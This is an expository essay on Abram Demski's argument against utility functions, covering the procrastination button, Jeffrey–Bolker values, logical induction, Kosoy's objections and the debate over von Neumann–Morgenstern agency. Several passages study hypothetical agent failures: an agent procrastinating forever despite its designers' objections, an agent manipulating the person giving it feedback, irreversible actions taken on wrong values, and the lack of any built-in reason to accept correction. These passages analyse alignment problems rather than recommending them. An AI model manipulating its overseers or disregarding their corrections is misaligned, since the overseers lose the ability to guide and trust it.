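The agents in the previous section found out each day how much they had earned. An agent can also have a goal whose outcome need not be known by any particular day. Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) describes an agent with a button. Pressing it on any day is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. The agent loses nothing by waiting one more day, however long it has already waited, but it gets −10 if it waits forever.

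Under one common account of rational preference, no agent can have this goal. Demski rejects that account and suggests that an agent could hold its utilities the way a logical inductor holds its probabilities, as estimates it keeps revising.

### Three assumptions about utility

Demski calls the rejected account reductive utility. On this account, a world is one complete physical configuration of the universe, such as a list of where every particle is and how it is moving. A rational agent's beliefs are about which world is actual.

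The account then adds a utility function that gives each world a number. Once the physical facts are fixed, there are no further moral facts to be unsure about. If the universe is made of quarks and the agent cares about beauty or consciousness, the utility function has to compute from the quarks where beauty and consciousness are. The agent's values therefore depend on its theory of physics, and it has to rebuild the function if it discovers that quarks are not fundamental.

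The remaining assumption is that the utility function is computable. An endless string of bits describes a world, with each bit giving the answer to one yes-or-no question about it. Some program must be able to take this string and a margin of error and, after a finite time, print a number within that margin of the world's utility.

Demski had heard this view only in conversation and admitted that it might be a straw man. But Ben Pace, who later reviewed the essay, wrote that he had held the view himself when he read it.

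The usual reason for requiring a computable utility function is that a program cannot use a function it cannot evaluate. One reader of the essay objected that people do this all the time. For example, a general can see that a move makes victory more likely without being able to calculate the probability of victory. Demski replied that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, also judges positions by estimates, but it learns to make them from feedback, which requires computing the utility at some point, such as when a game is over. An agent that keeps waiting to press the button never reaches such a point.

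### Later or never

We can write a world as a string of bits, one per day, with a 1 on the day the agent presses the button and a 0 on every other day. Suppose a program computes the utility, and we give it the string of endless zeros and a margin of 1. The agent never presses the button in this world, so the program must print a number no higher than −9. It also has to finish, so it can read only finitely many bits. Say the last bit it reads is for day 1,000.

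Suppose we give the program the string whose only 1 is on day 1,001. The program reads the same zeros as before, so it prints the same number. But this world is worth 10, so that number is off by at least 19. So no program can compute this utility function. The argument works for any margin of error below 10. With a margin of 10, a program could print 0 for every world.

Adding the agent's source code to the description does not help in general, because no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever press the button, just as none can determine for every program whether it will halt.

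For any computable utility function and any margin, some finite number of bits must settle the utility to within that margin. A discounted version of the goal meets this condition. Suppose pressing on day t is worth 10 × 2^−t and never pressing is worth 0. After ten days of zeros, any later press is worth less than 0.01, so a program computing the utility to within 0.01 can stop there and print 0.

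As Demski notes, a defender of reductive utility could welcome this result, because it rules out goals that lead to paradoxes. But it also means that events in the far future can make almost no difference to utility. No computable utility function can express the preferences of someone who cares a great deal whether a civilisation lasts forever or dies out after a trillion years, and who would care just as much if the period were any longer.

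If each description of a world starts with an extra bit, which is 1 if the agent ever presses the button, a program can find the utility by reading that bit. This doesn't really get around the proof, because some strings now describe no world. For example, a 1 followed by endless zeros would mean that the agent presses the button some day but not on any particular day. In the discussion under the essay, Demski challenged readers to find a description language that makes the utility computable, covers every world and has no such invalid strings.

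No such language exists if a program can also determine from a description whether the agent pressed the button on any given day. Take a series of descriptions in which the first press comes after day 1, after day 2, after day 3 and so on. Infinitely many of them start with the same bit, infinitely many of those share their second bit, and continuing this way gives an endless string. The program that computes the utility reads only finitely many bits of this string. Some descriptions in the series start with the same bits, so the program outputs the utility of a world in which the agent presses the button. The program that checks a given day, such as day 500, also reads only finitely many bits. Some description in which the first press comes after day 500 starts with those bits, so the program finds no press on that day. The same holds for every other day, so the string describes an agent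 that presses the button some day but on no particular day, which is impossible.

Another reader suggested using only two outcomes, "pressed" and "never pressed". The utility of each is then trivial to compute, and all the difficulty lies in the agent's probabilities. Demski answered that an agent's model of the world has to include what it observes, which is only whether it has pressed the button on each day so far. If the utility function uses two outcomes but the agent's beliefs cover much more, utility is no longer a function of the worlds those beliefs are about, and the reader has already given up part of the reductive account.

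### Values for events

The older Jeffrey–Bolker theory, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, assigns probabilities and utilities directly to events, without using worlds. In Demski's reading, an event is anything the agent can think about, such as "it rains tomorrow" or "the agent presses the button some day". Tables and chairs have the same standing as quarks, because the agent infers all of them from what it perceives. Events combine through "and", "or" and "not", but they don't have to be sets of complete worlds. The axioms even assume that the agent can always divide an event further by adding detail.

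The utilities of events have to fit together. For any two events E and A,

U(E) = [U(E and A) × P(E and A) + U(E and not A) × P(E and not A)] / P(E).

The value of E is the average value of the two ways it can happen, weighted by their probabilities. Under reductive utility, an agent starts with the utilities of worlds and averages them to get the value of an event. In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, the agent can value all three events directly, and the equation only requires those values to be consistent.

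Suppose the agent starts with probability 1/2 that it will never press the button and probability 1/2 × 2^−t that it will press it on day t, so 1/4 for day 1, 1/8 for day 2 and so on. All these probabilities, including the 1/2 for never pressing, add up to 1. The expected utility at the start is 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 10 = 0.

Let E be "the agent does not press on day 1", which has probability 3/4, and let A be "the agent presses on a later day". Then "E and A" has probability 1/4 and is worth 10, while "E and not A" has probability 1/2 and is worth −10. The formula gives U(E) = (2.5 − 5) / 0.75, or about −3.33.

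After n days without a press, the probability of a later press is 1/(1 + 2ⁿ), and the expected utility is −10 + 20/(1 + 2ⁿ).

| Days without a press | Probability of a later press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.33 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6.00 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.78 |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | −9.98 |

A program can easily calculate every number in this table, although no program can compute the utility function on worlds. The agent starts with a probability for "never" and updates it each day, so it does not have to find out whether "never" is true.

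An agent with these beliefs would press the button on day 1, because pressing is worth 10 and not pressing is worth −3.33. Its starting probability of 1/2 for "never" would then be a poor prediction of its own behaviour. Demski uses the example only to show how an agent can keep such values consistent. The button comes from the original procrastination paradox, which is about the harder problem of how an agent can work out from its own program whether it will ever press.

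Any agent with a computable utility function and computable probabilities can also calculate Jeffrey–Bolker values for events, by averaging utilities. Demski thinks that some agents can calculate these values without a computable utility function, and that Jeffrey–Bolker theory therefore covers more of the agents that a program could implement, but grants that this still needs a detailed proof.

One reader thought the theory poorly described how people decide, since people imagine possible outcomes, judge how good and how likely each one is, and combine the two judgments. Demski replied that the theory allows this too. An agent can break an event into parts, estimate the value and probability of each part, and combine the estimates with the formula. It can then break down those parts in the same way, and it never has to imagine an outcome that specifies everything it cares about.

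Another objection was that the theory seems to start from a fixed prior, which the agent changes only by learning that an event has happened. People also change their probabilities just by thinking. The logical induction version of Demski's proposal allows for this.

### Utility as a number the agent never finishes estimating

In that version, the agent may revise its expectations in any way, as long as the expectations are not too easy to exploit. Its utility is a logically uncertain variable. Garrabrant and colleagues define such variables as lying between 0 and 1, but note that the definition extends easily to any bounded range.

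For the button, the variable is the number that equals 10 if the agent presses on some day and −10 if it never does. The agent is a program, so arithmetic can describe what it does each day, and the axioms prove that exactly one number fits this description. That is enough for the definition, even if no proof ever shows which number it is. The expected utility on a given day is then about

20 × P("the agent presses the button some day") − 10.

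At a price of 0.80, this is 6. The agent never has to evaluate a whole world, and Demski says there is no longer any need for a utility function.

Demski's verdict on the simple button problem is that such an agent presses the button if it has any uncertainty at all. Suppose it waited forever. The axioms would then never prove that it presses the button, so by non-dogmatism the price of "the agent presses the button some day" would settle below 1, perhaps at 0.97. Waiting would be worth about 9.4 and pressing 10, so the agent would press. (This assumes that the inductor has learned that pressing today counts as pressing some day. Otherwise a false belief about pressing could last, like the one about the ten dollars in the previous section.)

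The agent's probability that it will press the button some day also does not have to equal the sum of its probabilities for day 1, day 2, day 3 and so on. Standard probability theory requires them to be equal, and Demski traces the difficulty of computing utilities to this rule. The Jeffrey–Bolker theory does not require it, and an agent that can adjust only finitely many beliefs at a time cannot enforce it. But without the rule, an agent can be sure that it will press the button some day while expecting not to press it on any particular day.

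### An agent that always expects to press later

Demski warns that an agent based on logical induction could procrastinate forever if there is a real benefit to waiting. Whether it does depends on how the benefit changes over time.

Suppose pressing the button on day t is worth 10 − 1/t, so 9 on day 1, 9.5 on day 2 and 9.9 on day 10. Never pressing it is still worth −10. No day is the best one, because the agent could always do slightly better by pressing a day later. But this agent can't wait forever. If it did, its probability of ever pressing would again settle below 1. If that limit were 0.97, waiting would be worth at most 9.4, which is less than pressing is worth from day 2 on. So the agent would press once its probability was close to 0.97.

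The outcome is different if the possible gain from waiting doesn't shrink. Suppose pressing is worth 5 until a certain computer search finishes and 10 from then on. Like the search for a contradiction in an earlier section, this search runs forever, but the axioms do not prove it. Some logical inductors settle on a probability of 0.90 that it will finish. Suppose the agent expects to press the button as soon as the search finishes and never to press it otherwise. Then waiting is worth

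0.90 × 10 − 0.10 × 10 = 8,

which is more than the 5 it would get for pressing now. The agent makes the same comparison every day and never presses the button. Its actual utility is −10.

Its beliefs are still coherent in the limit. As with the search for a contradiction, the 0.90 is assigned to extensions of the axioms in which the search finishes after a nonstandard number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues show that an inductor's limit expectation of a variable is its ordinary average under the limit probabilities. This average gives the full value of 10 to an extension in which the agent presses the button on a nonstandard day, although no such day will come.

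Demski also compares an agent's false belief that it will stop procrastinating to a belief in nonstandard numbers. Logical induction does not guarantee correct beliefs about whether an agent will ever stop putting something off, just as it does not guarantee them about whether a program will ever halt. From the agent's point of view, it has examined its decisions as well as it can and found that it probably won't wait forever.

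The people who built such a system might strongly object to its behaviour, so Demski counts this as a problem for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Demski asks how people could give a system feedback that would prevent the mistake. In the discussion under the essay, Demski added that no foolproof test can show that an agent will procrastinate forever, so people's own judgement has to be the standard. If they see what the system is doing and want it to press the button now, the system should treat this as information about what they value.

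This would help in the example, because a person who says "press it now" gives the agent evidence that no proof would have provided. But the person also has to decide when the agent has waited long enough, and may be as wrong as the agent about whether the search will finish.

### Kosoy's objections

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning agents, reviewed the essay in the winter of 2021–22 for the *2020 Review*, in which readers of the forum LessWrong looked back at its posts from 2020. Kosoy agreed that an agent's values should not depend on the details of physics, but she thought the Jeffrey–Bolker theory gives only a hint of a solution. A full theory would have to specify the language in which the agent forms its events and how observations change their values, and include a proof that such agents behave well. Demski seemed to expect logical induction to supply all this,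 but had not shown that it does.

Kosoy also doubted that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions. Researchers do not yet fully understand rational agents with computable ones, and she thought it more useful to study the simplest interesting case before generalising. She did not think Demski had given a good enough reason to go further.

Her most specific objection is that the values of events can be uncomputable too. In Demski's example, the agent starts with a probability of exactly 1/2 for "never", which makes the later values easy to calculate. Suppose instead that someone picks a random computer program by tossing a coin for each of its bits, and the button is pressed on day n if the program halts after exactly n steps. A computer can easily simulate this process day by day. But the probability that the button is ever pressed is the probability that a random program halts, and no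 program can compute this number, which is called Chaitin's constant.

Suppose we knew the first ten binary digits of Chaitin's constant. We could run all programs side by side and add up the probabilities of those that had halted, until the total reached the number given by these digits. A program of at most ten bits has a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰, so if one halted later, it would push the total above Chaitin's constant, which is impossible. Any such program still running at this point would therefore run forever. If we could compute as many digits as we needed, we could tell in this way whether any given program halts, which Turing's result rules out.

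The expected utility at the start is 10 less than 20 times Chaitin's constant, so no program can compute it. It remains uncomputable however many days pass without a press. After 100 days, for example, we can calculate the probability that a random program halts within 100 steps. If we could also compute the chance of a later press, we could combine the two to get Chaitin's constant.

Demski had granted that the calculations could become extremely difficult with a complicated prior. Kosoy's example shows that they can be impossible even when the prior is easy to simulate. Assigning values to events is therefore not enough to make an agent computable, and Kosoy asked how often a program could calculate those values when the utility function is uncomputable.

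A logical inductor could still produce an estimate every day, if its axioms can describe Chaitin's constant. It would treat the constant as a logically uncertain variable, and its expectations would converge, but to a number that is too high. For each program that halts, the axioms prove that it does, so in every consistent extension the constant is at least as large as its true value. In some extensions it is larger by a definite amount, because if the axioms ruled out every larger value, we could approximate the constant from above as well as below and so compute it, which is impossible. By non-dogmatism, the inductor gives these extensions positive probability, which raises the average. Even in the limit, the agent would be too optimistic about the button.

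### Keeping the utility function

Kosoy also argued that an agent can revise its physics without giving up its utility function. Her alternative uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory she developed with Alex Appel. Filan explained, when introducing an interview with her, that the theory is meant for agents whose environment may not match any possibility they can consider.

The AXRP podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), part of a series on AI safety research, illustrates the idea with an endless string of bits. A Bayesian reasoner might treat every bit in an odd position as the toss of a fair coin. This reasoner gives probability 0 to only a third of these bits being ones in the long run, so the prior excludes the truth if that happens. An infra-Bayesian agent can replace the single prior with a set of probability distributions that includes both possibilities.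 The agent rates an action by the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set gives it. If the set covers every frequency of ones from a third to two thirds, a bet that pays 1 dollar when the next odd bit is a one is worth about 33 cents to this agent.

Infra-Bayesian physicalism applies this method to agents that are part of the universe they reason about. Utility depends on which computations the universe runs, so the agent can change its mind about what the universe is made of and keep the same utility function. Kosoy acknowledged drawbacks, mainly the theory's monotonicity principle, under which an agent can never treat the running of an additional computation as bad in itself. If a suffering mind is a computation, such an agent could not simply prefer that it not exist.

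In the comments under the essay, Demski and a critic discussed a simpler alternative. Someone who cares about people could have a utility function defined in terms of people from the start, and could later learn from physics what people are made of without changing the function. Demski doubted that all values have such a clear subject. Someone might value beautiful things even if nobody ever sees them, and which objects that utility function would have to describe is hard to say. The critic thought that a preference this abstract was not well defined and asked for a simpler example, such as an agent that wants as many diamonds as possible.

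### Demski's defence of uncomputable goals

The same critic argued that utility functions like the button's may leave an agent with no best plan, for example when pressing on day t is worth 10 − 1/t. Demski suggested looking instead for a limit on how much an agent loses. A logical inductor is never perfect either, but the criterion limits what traders can gain from its mistakes. Demski expected such a limit to be harder to find for utilities than for beliefs.

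Demski allowed uncomputable utility functions to describe every type of preference that can't be exploited, so that the theory would not rule out some preferences people actually have. Demski hoped this would eventually make it easier to prove that agents learn well, but admitted having done nothing yet to test that hope.

A reader suggested that a utility function might only have to be limit-computable, a weaker requirement that the button's utility meets. A program can guess −10 until the agent presses the button and 10 from then on, much as the simple reasoner in an earlier section gives a sentence probability 0 until it finds a proof. The reader was not convinced that a rational agent should have such a utility function.

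In a later reply to Pace's review, Demski conceded that the essay had set up a "false dichotomy for illustration" by combining three separate points. An agent can have beliefs about events without having a set of complete worlds. It can assign utilities directly to events. If it does, there is less reason to expect the matching utility function on worlds to be computable. Demski credited most of this to Jeffrey, who had worked it out decades earlier.

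Kosoy's random program counts only against the hope that values for events will be easy to compute when a utility function is not. Even if all of an agent's goals had computable utility functions, it could still have reason to value events directly, because it may be able to judge whether a promise was kept without knowing what the universe is made of.

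## Values as the limit of deliberation: how far the parallel holds

The button's utility has a short definition, even though no program can compute it. Nobody can write such a definition for everything a person values. In 2021, some months before Kosoy reviewed Demski's essay, the two discussed whether a person's values might still resemble a logical inductor's limit probabilities, in the comments on Demski's post *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*.

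The post is mainly about how an agent should judge actions it does not take. The agent never sees the results of those actions, but a person supervising it can point out judgements that look badly wrong. People can give such feedback only occasionally, and they are poor at putting numbers on rewards. Demski suggested modelling the person as a logical inductor. The person's early feedback could then be very inaccurate, as an inductor's early prices can be. The person's utility would be a logically uncertain variable, so there might be no explicit utility function for the agent to learn. Philosophical deliberation would correspond to prices settling. Demski didn't expect this model to prevent an agent from manipulating the person, and mostly assumed that the feedback is uncorrupted.

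### Demski and Kosoy on where values come from

Kosoy thought her own theory could already handle an agent that changes its mind by thinking. In an extension she calls Turing RL, the agent treats the results of computations as observations. To someone who watches only the agent's beliefs about the physical world, it seems to change its mind for no reason, but it has received "secret evidence" from mathematics.

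Demski accepted this as one description but wanted a theory that doesn't have to say what the evidence was. A person may sleep on a decision and wake up with a firmer and different view, without being able to name anything they learned. Demski had defended such changes in *Radical Probabilism* (2020), which develops ideas of Richard Jeffrey's. Let P be a reasoner's probabilities before it observes E, and Q its probabilities afterwards. The standard theory assumes that Q(E) = 1 and that Q(H given E) = P(H given E). Since E is now certain, it follows that

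Q(H) = Q(H given E) = P(H given E),

which is Bayesian updating. The standard theory also assumes that beliefs change only through observation. Radical probabilism keeps the laws of probability and drops these other assumptions. Logical induction is looser still, because an inductor's prices obey the laws of probability only approximately on any given day.

Demski then applied this to values. People's preferences change over time, sometimes irrationally and sometimes through legitimate deliberation, and people tend to correct their worst inconsistencies eventually. Demski found it hard to imagine having had a true utility function all along, and more natural to think that people have some preferences now and revise them, mostly in ways they endorse. If the revisions converge on a utility function, that function is a result of the deliberation, not something chosen beforehand that people were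 designed to find.

Kosoy found it fairly easy to imagine having a fixed utility function, except that her discounting of the future is inconsistent over time. Someone with this inconsistency might prefer 100 dollars today to 110 tomorrow, but also prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30. On day 30, they will want the 100 instead. Demski replied that this view treats every change of preference as a matter of timing and ignores deliberation.

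She also questioned the betting standard itself, asking why an agent should care about traders who could exploit it if its environment makes those trades impossible. She thought standards for beliefs should come from what helps an agent achieve its goals. Demski admitted that this is a weakness, but thought the many appealing properties that follow from betting arguments count strongly in their favour.

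Demski next asked whether an agent can sensibly pursue a goal that is only limit-computable, such as pressing the button some day. Kosoy was sceptical of utility functions that refer to an unlimited future. She leaned towards finitism or constructivism, philosophies of mathematics whose adherents distrust claims about completed infinities. Demski asked if she was confident enough to build a system for learning human values that could not represent such a goal. She answered that it is easier to be confident about a general theory of rationality than about any detailed claim about human values. If the best theory ruled out some utility functions but left a rich variety, she would try to describe human values within its limits while checking whether those limits could be relaxed.

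Demski proposed thinking of human values as the endpoint of philosophical deliberation about values. This endpoint seems to be limit-computable but may not be computable. People who reached it might turn out to have a compact, computable description of their values, but Demski saw no reason to assume so.

Kosoy saw some appeal in this, but could also imagine that human values are more or less fixed and that philosophical deliberation is a "show" with a strategic purpose. A person who argues for generosity might then be advertising themselves as a good partner, and we would learn little from the argument about what they want. She said a theory with all the advantages of infra-Bayesianism and a wider class of utility functions would convince her. Logical induction was not such a theory. She also wanted to see a rigorous theorem about problems like the button.

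Demski agreed that logical induction does not offer this, but suspected that a broader theory contains both, perhaps as a market in which each good has separate buying and selling prices. The infra-Bayesian agent in the example from AXRP would pay at most 33 cents for a dollar bet that the next odd bit is a one, but would sell the same bet for no less than 67. A logical inductor gives each bet a single price, which can change as it computes more. The combined agent, which nobody in the exchange knew how to construct, would have a gap between its two prices, and both could change with more computation.

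The two theories are incomplete in different ways. Demski had an account of how evaluations can change, but no theorem showing that an agent with such evaluations acts well. Kosoy wanted guarantees about action, but acknowledged that even for ordinary Bayesian agents, practical algorithms with such guarantees exist only for simple families of hypotheses, such as environments with few states.

### Prices, traders and the limit

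In Demski's parallel, a price corresponds to what a person currently thinks something is worth. This part holds fairly well, because people often have to evaluate options before they know how their values apply. A participant in a later discussion gave the example of designing a vase to be strong, light, cheap and beautiful. The usual method is to combine these qualities into a single score with fixed weights, but designers may not know what trade-offs they prefer until they can compare several finished vases. The first weights, like early prices, are useful for getting started and likely to change.

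The correspondence between traders and criticisms is weaker. Suppose someone values saving a nearby stranger at 100 and a distant stranger at 20, but also believes that distance makes no difference. A critic can point out the conflict, much as a trader can profit when a sentence and its negation are both priced at 0.60. But the inductor's algorithm eventually includes every polynomial-time trader, while a person hears only a few criticisms, often from people with an interest in the answer. A trader who makes bad bets on provable claims loses money, whereas a persuasive bad argument about value can remain influential for as long as nothing tests it.

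Demski also wanted present evaluations to agree with expected later ones, as a logical inductor's probabilities do. If someone thinks a year's reflection has an 80 per cent chance of leading them to value a friendship at 50 and a 20 per cent chance of leading them to value it at 0, they should value it at 40 now. This makes sense only if they trust the reflection. Someone who expects a cult to change their mind has no reason to adopt the cult's values in advance.

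The limit falls slightly short of a completed utility function. Suppose a person's deliberation never settles whether a painting that nobody will see again has any value. If its value is either 1 or 0 and the axioms prove neither, an inductor's expectation of that value might converge to 0.60. By non-dogmatism, it cannot converge to 0 or 1. The limit would then give every event a coherent expected utility but leave some questions of value permanently uncertain.

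Whether the endpoint is limit-computable depends on what we count as deliberation. If a program could reproduce a person's deliberation and the person's evaluations converged, the endpoint would be limit-computable by definition. If the person also never changed their mind after the age of sixty, the endpoint would be computable, because a program could simulate them up to that age and output their evaluations. But real people also learn from experience and from each other, so where they end up may depend on what happens to them. The convergence theorem also applies only to reasoners that meet the logical induction criterion, and nobody has shown that people meet it.

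### What settles a bet about value

A bet on a digit of π is settled when the deductive process lists a proof, but nothing comparable settles a bet on whether loyalty matters more than honesty. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, raises the same difficulty for any system meant to learn its final values. The system seems to need a further standard to judge one supposedly final value against another, and that standard would then be the final value.

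One possible answer is that there are moral facts, much as there are mathematical facts. But logical induction also requires a procedure that lists the facts, and no one has such a procedure for ethics.

Another option is to define the value of something as whatever the person's own evaluation will settle at. This makes every stable evaluation correct. Whether a person's estimate of the value of loyalty settles at 0.30 or 0.90, it will be right, so the definition doesn't help the person choose between the two.

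The definition is more useful to a second agent that is trying to learn the person's values. If the person states each January how much they value loyalty, a bet on next January's statement can be settled then. We can therefore test the agent's predictions of later statements, but not its predictions of the limit, because any finite series of statements is compatible with any limit.

Garrabrant and colleagues' proofs of convergence and coherence cover even sentences that can be neither proved nor disproved, but provability induction, calibration and unbiasedness all concern sentences that can be. So if nothing ever settles questions of value, a logical inductor's evaluations of them will still become stable and consistent with each other, but the theorems do not guarantee any kind of accuracy.

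Human deliberation may also have more than one endpoint. Two logical inductors can disagree permanently about the consistency of arithmetic, and two people could likewise consider the same arguments and settle on different values for the suffering of animals. Someone designing an agent for both people could not rely on deliberation to settle the difference, and would have to choose between their values or find a fair way to combine them.

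Even if an agent's values would eventually converge on good ones, we could infer little about its values now. An inductor's prices can be nonsense for any finite time, and sixty years of deliberation is only about 22,000 days. An inductor can correct a wrong price for a sentence later, but an agent can't always undo what it did because of a wrong value. If it values an ancient forest at 0 one day and has it cut down, correcting that value the next day won't restore the forest. Demski counts it as an advantage of the model that a person's early feedback may be bad, but an agent that acts on such feedback needs some other protection against irreversible mistakes.

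### Designing for values that are still changing

Demski had described the kind of learning this would require in *Learning Normativity* (2020), where "normativity" means correct behaviour, or what people try to express with the word "should". The paper's main example is language. People make mistakes in speech and writing, dictionaries contain errors, and linguists can't state rules that cover every case. Children still learn to speak correctly, and some surpass their teachers. A system that only imitates people's writing would also learn their spelling mistakes.

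The learner must therefore be able to decide later that any piece of feedback was wrong. Suppose a system gives a probability of 0.20 that a picture shows a cat, and a person labels it as a cat. In Jeffrey's method, the person also states what the new probability should be, such as 0.90. In the virtual evidence method, the person states only how strong the evidence is. If the label is nine times as likely when the picture shows a cat as when it doesn't, the odds rise from 1:4 to 9:4, and the probability becomes about 0.69. An equally strong "not a cat" label would bring it back to 0.20.

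Demski wanted systems to reinterpret feedback as well. A system might learn that a supervisor's judgement is worse just before lunch, or that "weird" sometimes means "unusual" and sometimes "bad".

People would also need to correct how a system reasons, which is difficult in ordinary Bayesian learning. Suppose programs A and B begin with the same code and have probabilities of 0.20 each, while program C has 0.60. A person examines A and rejects it because it reasons badly. Rescaling the other two raises B to 0.25 and C to 0.75. The system is now more confident in B, which may well have the same fault as A.

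Demski also did not expect anyone to write down a perfect loss function, the formula that scores a system during training. Designers could let the system learn what people value, but they would then have to specify how it should learn, and letting it learn how to learn raises the same problem again. Demski proposes allowing learning at every level. People can give explicit feedback at only a few levels, so *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* argues that lessons from one level have to carry over to the others.

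Demski's first attempt at such a system uses quantilizers, which optimise only mildly. A quantilizer might take a range of outputs considered safe, rank them by estimated value, and pick one at random from the top 1 per cent. If one in a million of the original outputs is catastrophic, the chance of picking a catastrophic one is at most 1 in 10,000. Learning could change the value estimates, the safe range and the percentage. Demski acknowledged that people may not understand a system well enough to correct its reasoning, and that a system that starts out badly could interpret every correction in a harmful way. The work has continued in the series *Pointing at Normativity*, whose latest listed post, on merging prediction and evidence, came about four years after the first.

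Three design ideas fit the parallel with logical induction, and the theorems support them to different degrees.

The best-supported claim is that an agent does not need a finished objective, because an inductor's estimates of a logically uncertain variable converge without one. But convergence does not guarantee that an agent will act well on those estimates. The agent that keeps expecting to press the button later is a counterexample.

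A second idea is to judge an agent by how it revises its evaluations instead of by what they are on a given day. The logical induction criterion is similar in that it applies to the whole sequence of prices. But any finite record of prices could belong to a logical inductor, so an inspector would have to examine the agent's program as well as its history. Inductors with very different limits can also satisfy the criterion, so we would need a further assumption that good methods of revision lead to good values.

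The theorems do not imply that an agent should leave room for correction. Self-trust gives an agent a reason to wait for its own later estimate when waiting does little harm, but not to defer to a person unless it already treats that person's judgement as evidence about its utility. Designers would have to build in that connection. In 2021 Demski was still hoping for a theorem that would combine learning from a person with trust between an agent and its successors. Kosoy's work suggests a more specific use for correction, since a supervisor who knows which actions are fatal could warn an agent that would otherwise have to learn by trying them.

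### Must a mind have a utility function?

Demski's proposal is part of a wider disagreement about a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. If the preferences meet four conditions, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The conditions are:

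- completeness, so that the agent can compare any two lotteries;
- transitivity, so that its preferences never go in a circle;
- continuity, so that no outcome is infinitely more important than another;
- independence, so that mixing two lotteries with the same third one does not change which is better.

In *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up*, online by January 2025, Anna Salamon asked whether every sufficiently intelligent mind would become an agent that always maximises a fixed utility function. She suspected that a mind could follow any of several simple mathematical patterns, each of which might reinforce itself for a while.

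In the discussion, Habryka defended the usual argument that an agent without a utility function can be exploited. Someone who pays for a taxi from New York to San Francisco and then another back has spent money to end up where they started. People avoid such trades unless they like taxi rides, even though they don't fully know what they care about. Habryka thinks an agent that can't be exploited behaves as if it had some utility function, but neither the agent nor anyone else needs to have access to that function, and the function may be useless for making decisions.

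This resembles Demski's picture, in which a person could be said to have a utility function only as the limit of a process. But Habryka's utility function describes the current behavior of an agent that nobody can exploit. A logical inductor is coherent only in the limit, and that limit doesn't describe its prices on any particular day.

Steven Byrnes objected that the argument works only for agents that care solely about the future state of the world. Other agents can accept that their behaviour loses money and still want to behave that way. The objection disappears if a utility function may also depend on the behaviour itself, but then every behaviour maximises some utility function. Another participant gave the example of a robot that does nothing but twitch.

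Other participants doubted that exploitation arguments support all four conditions. One described a parent whose first priority is to minimise the number of their children who die, and who considers everything else only to break ties. This violates continuity, because no amount of money could compensate for even a tiny increase in the risk of a child dying. Yet it is hard to see how anyone could exploit this parent through a cycle of trades, since the parent's preferences put all the lotteries in a consistent order.

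Independence is harder to defend for a mind made of parts. The discussion used Garrabrant's example of a couple who want to be fair to each other. Suppose they must live in her home town or his, and as a couple they consider the two equally good. Independence requires them to consider a coin toss between the towns as good as either town. But they may prefer the toss because it gives each of them a fair chance.

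Salamon added that keeping every part of a mind to one goal can take a lot of work. A mind that cares only about one branch of mathematics might make faster progress by creating researchers who love mathematics in general, because they would need less supervision. But those researchers would not share its goal. A mind might also discover ideas that destabilise its values, and it can't fully anticipate those ideas before discovering them.

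If such reasons never go away, a mind may not approach a utility function even in the limit. Salamon described how this could happen even as each part of the mind became more orderly. Whatever the mind had thought about for long enough, without changing its basic concepts, would come to fit a utility function, but at any given time its main concerns might be new ones that did not yet fit. Similarly, each of a logical inductor's prices settles while others are still changing. But the inductor's limit is coherent, while Salamon's mind might not have a coherent limit because it could keep revising its concepts.

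Another participant wanted a single, elegant replacement for von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, and did not expect to find several equally good alternatives. The participant argued that conceptual progress usually reveals more order than people could have imagined, as when Darwin brought order to biology with a kind of theory nobody before him could have described. Salamon answered that biology also contains variety, since animals find their way by sight, sonar and smell, and more than one system of reproduction is stable. Ngo's view in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* favours a unified theory. Ngo thinks the principles of agency are the same at every scale, so evidence from economics, sociology and politics can help explain artificial agents.

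Two logical inductors can meet the same standard and still disagree forever. A better theory of agency could likewise set common rules for how different kinds of mind revise their values, without making those values agree.

One participant proposed the Jeffrey–Bolker theory as an alternative to that of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which requires preferences over every lottery, including ones that could never occur. Jeffrey–Bolker agents need to compare only events they consider possible, and they can treat their own actions as events in the world they reason about. Their preferences still amount to maximising expected utility, so the theory would keep the part of the old one that Habryka defended.
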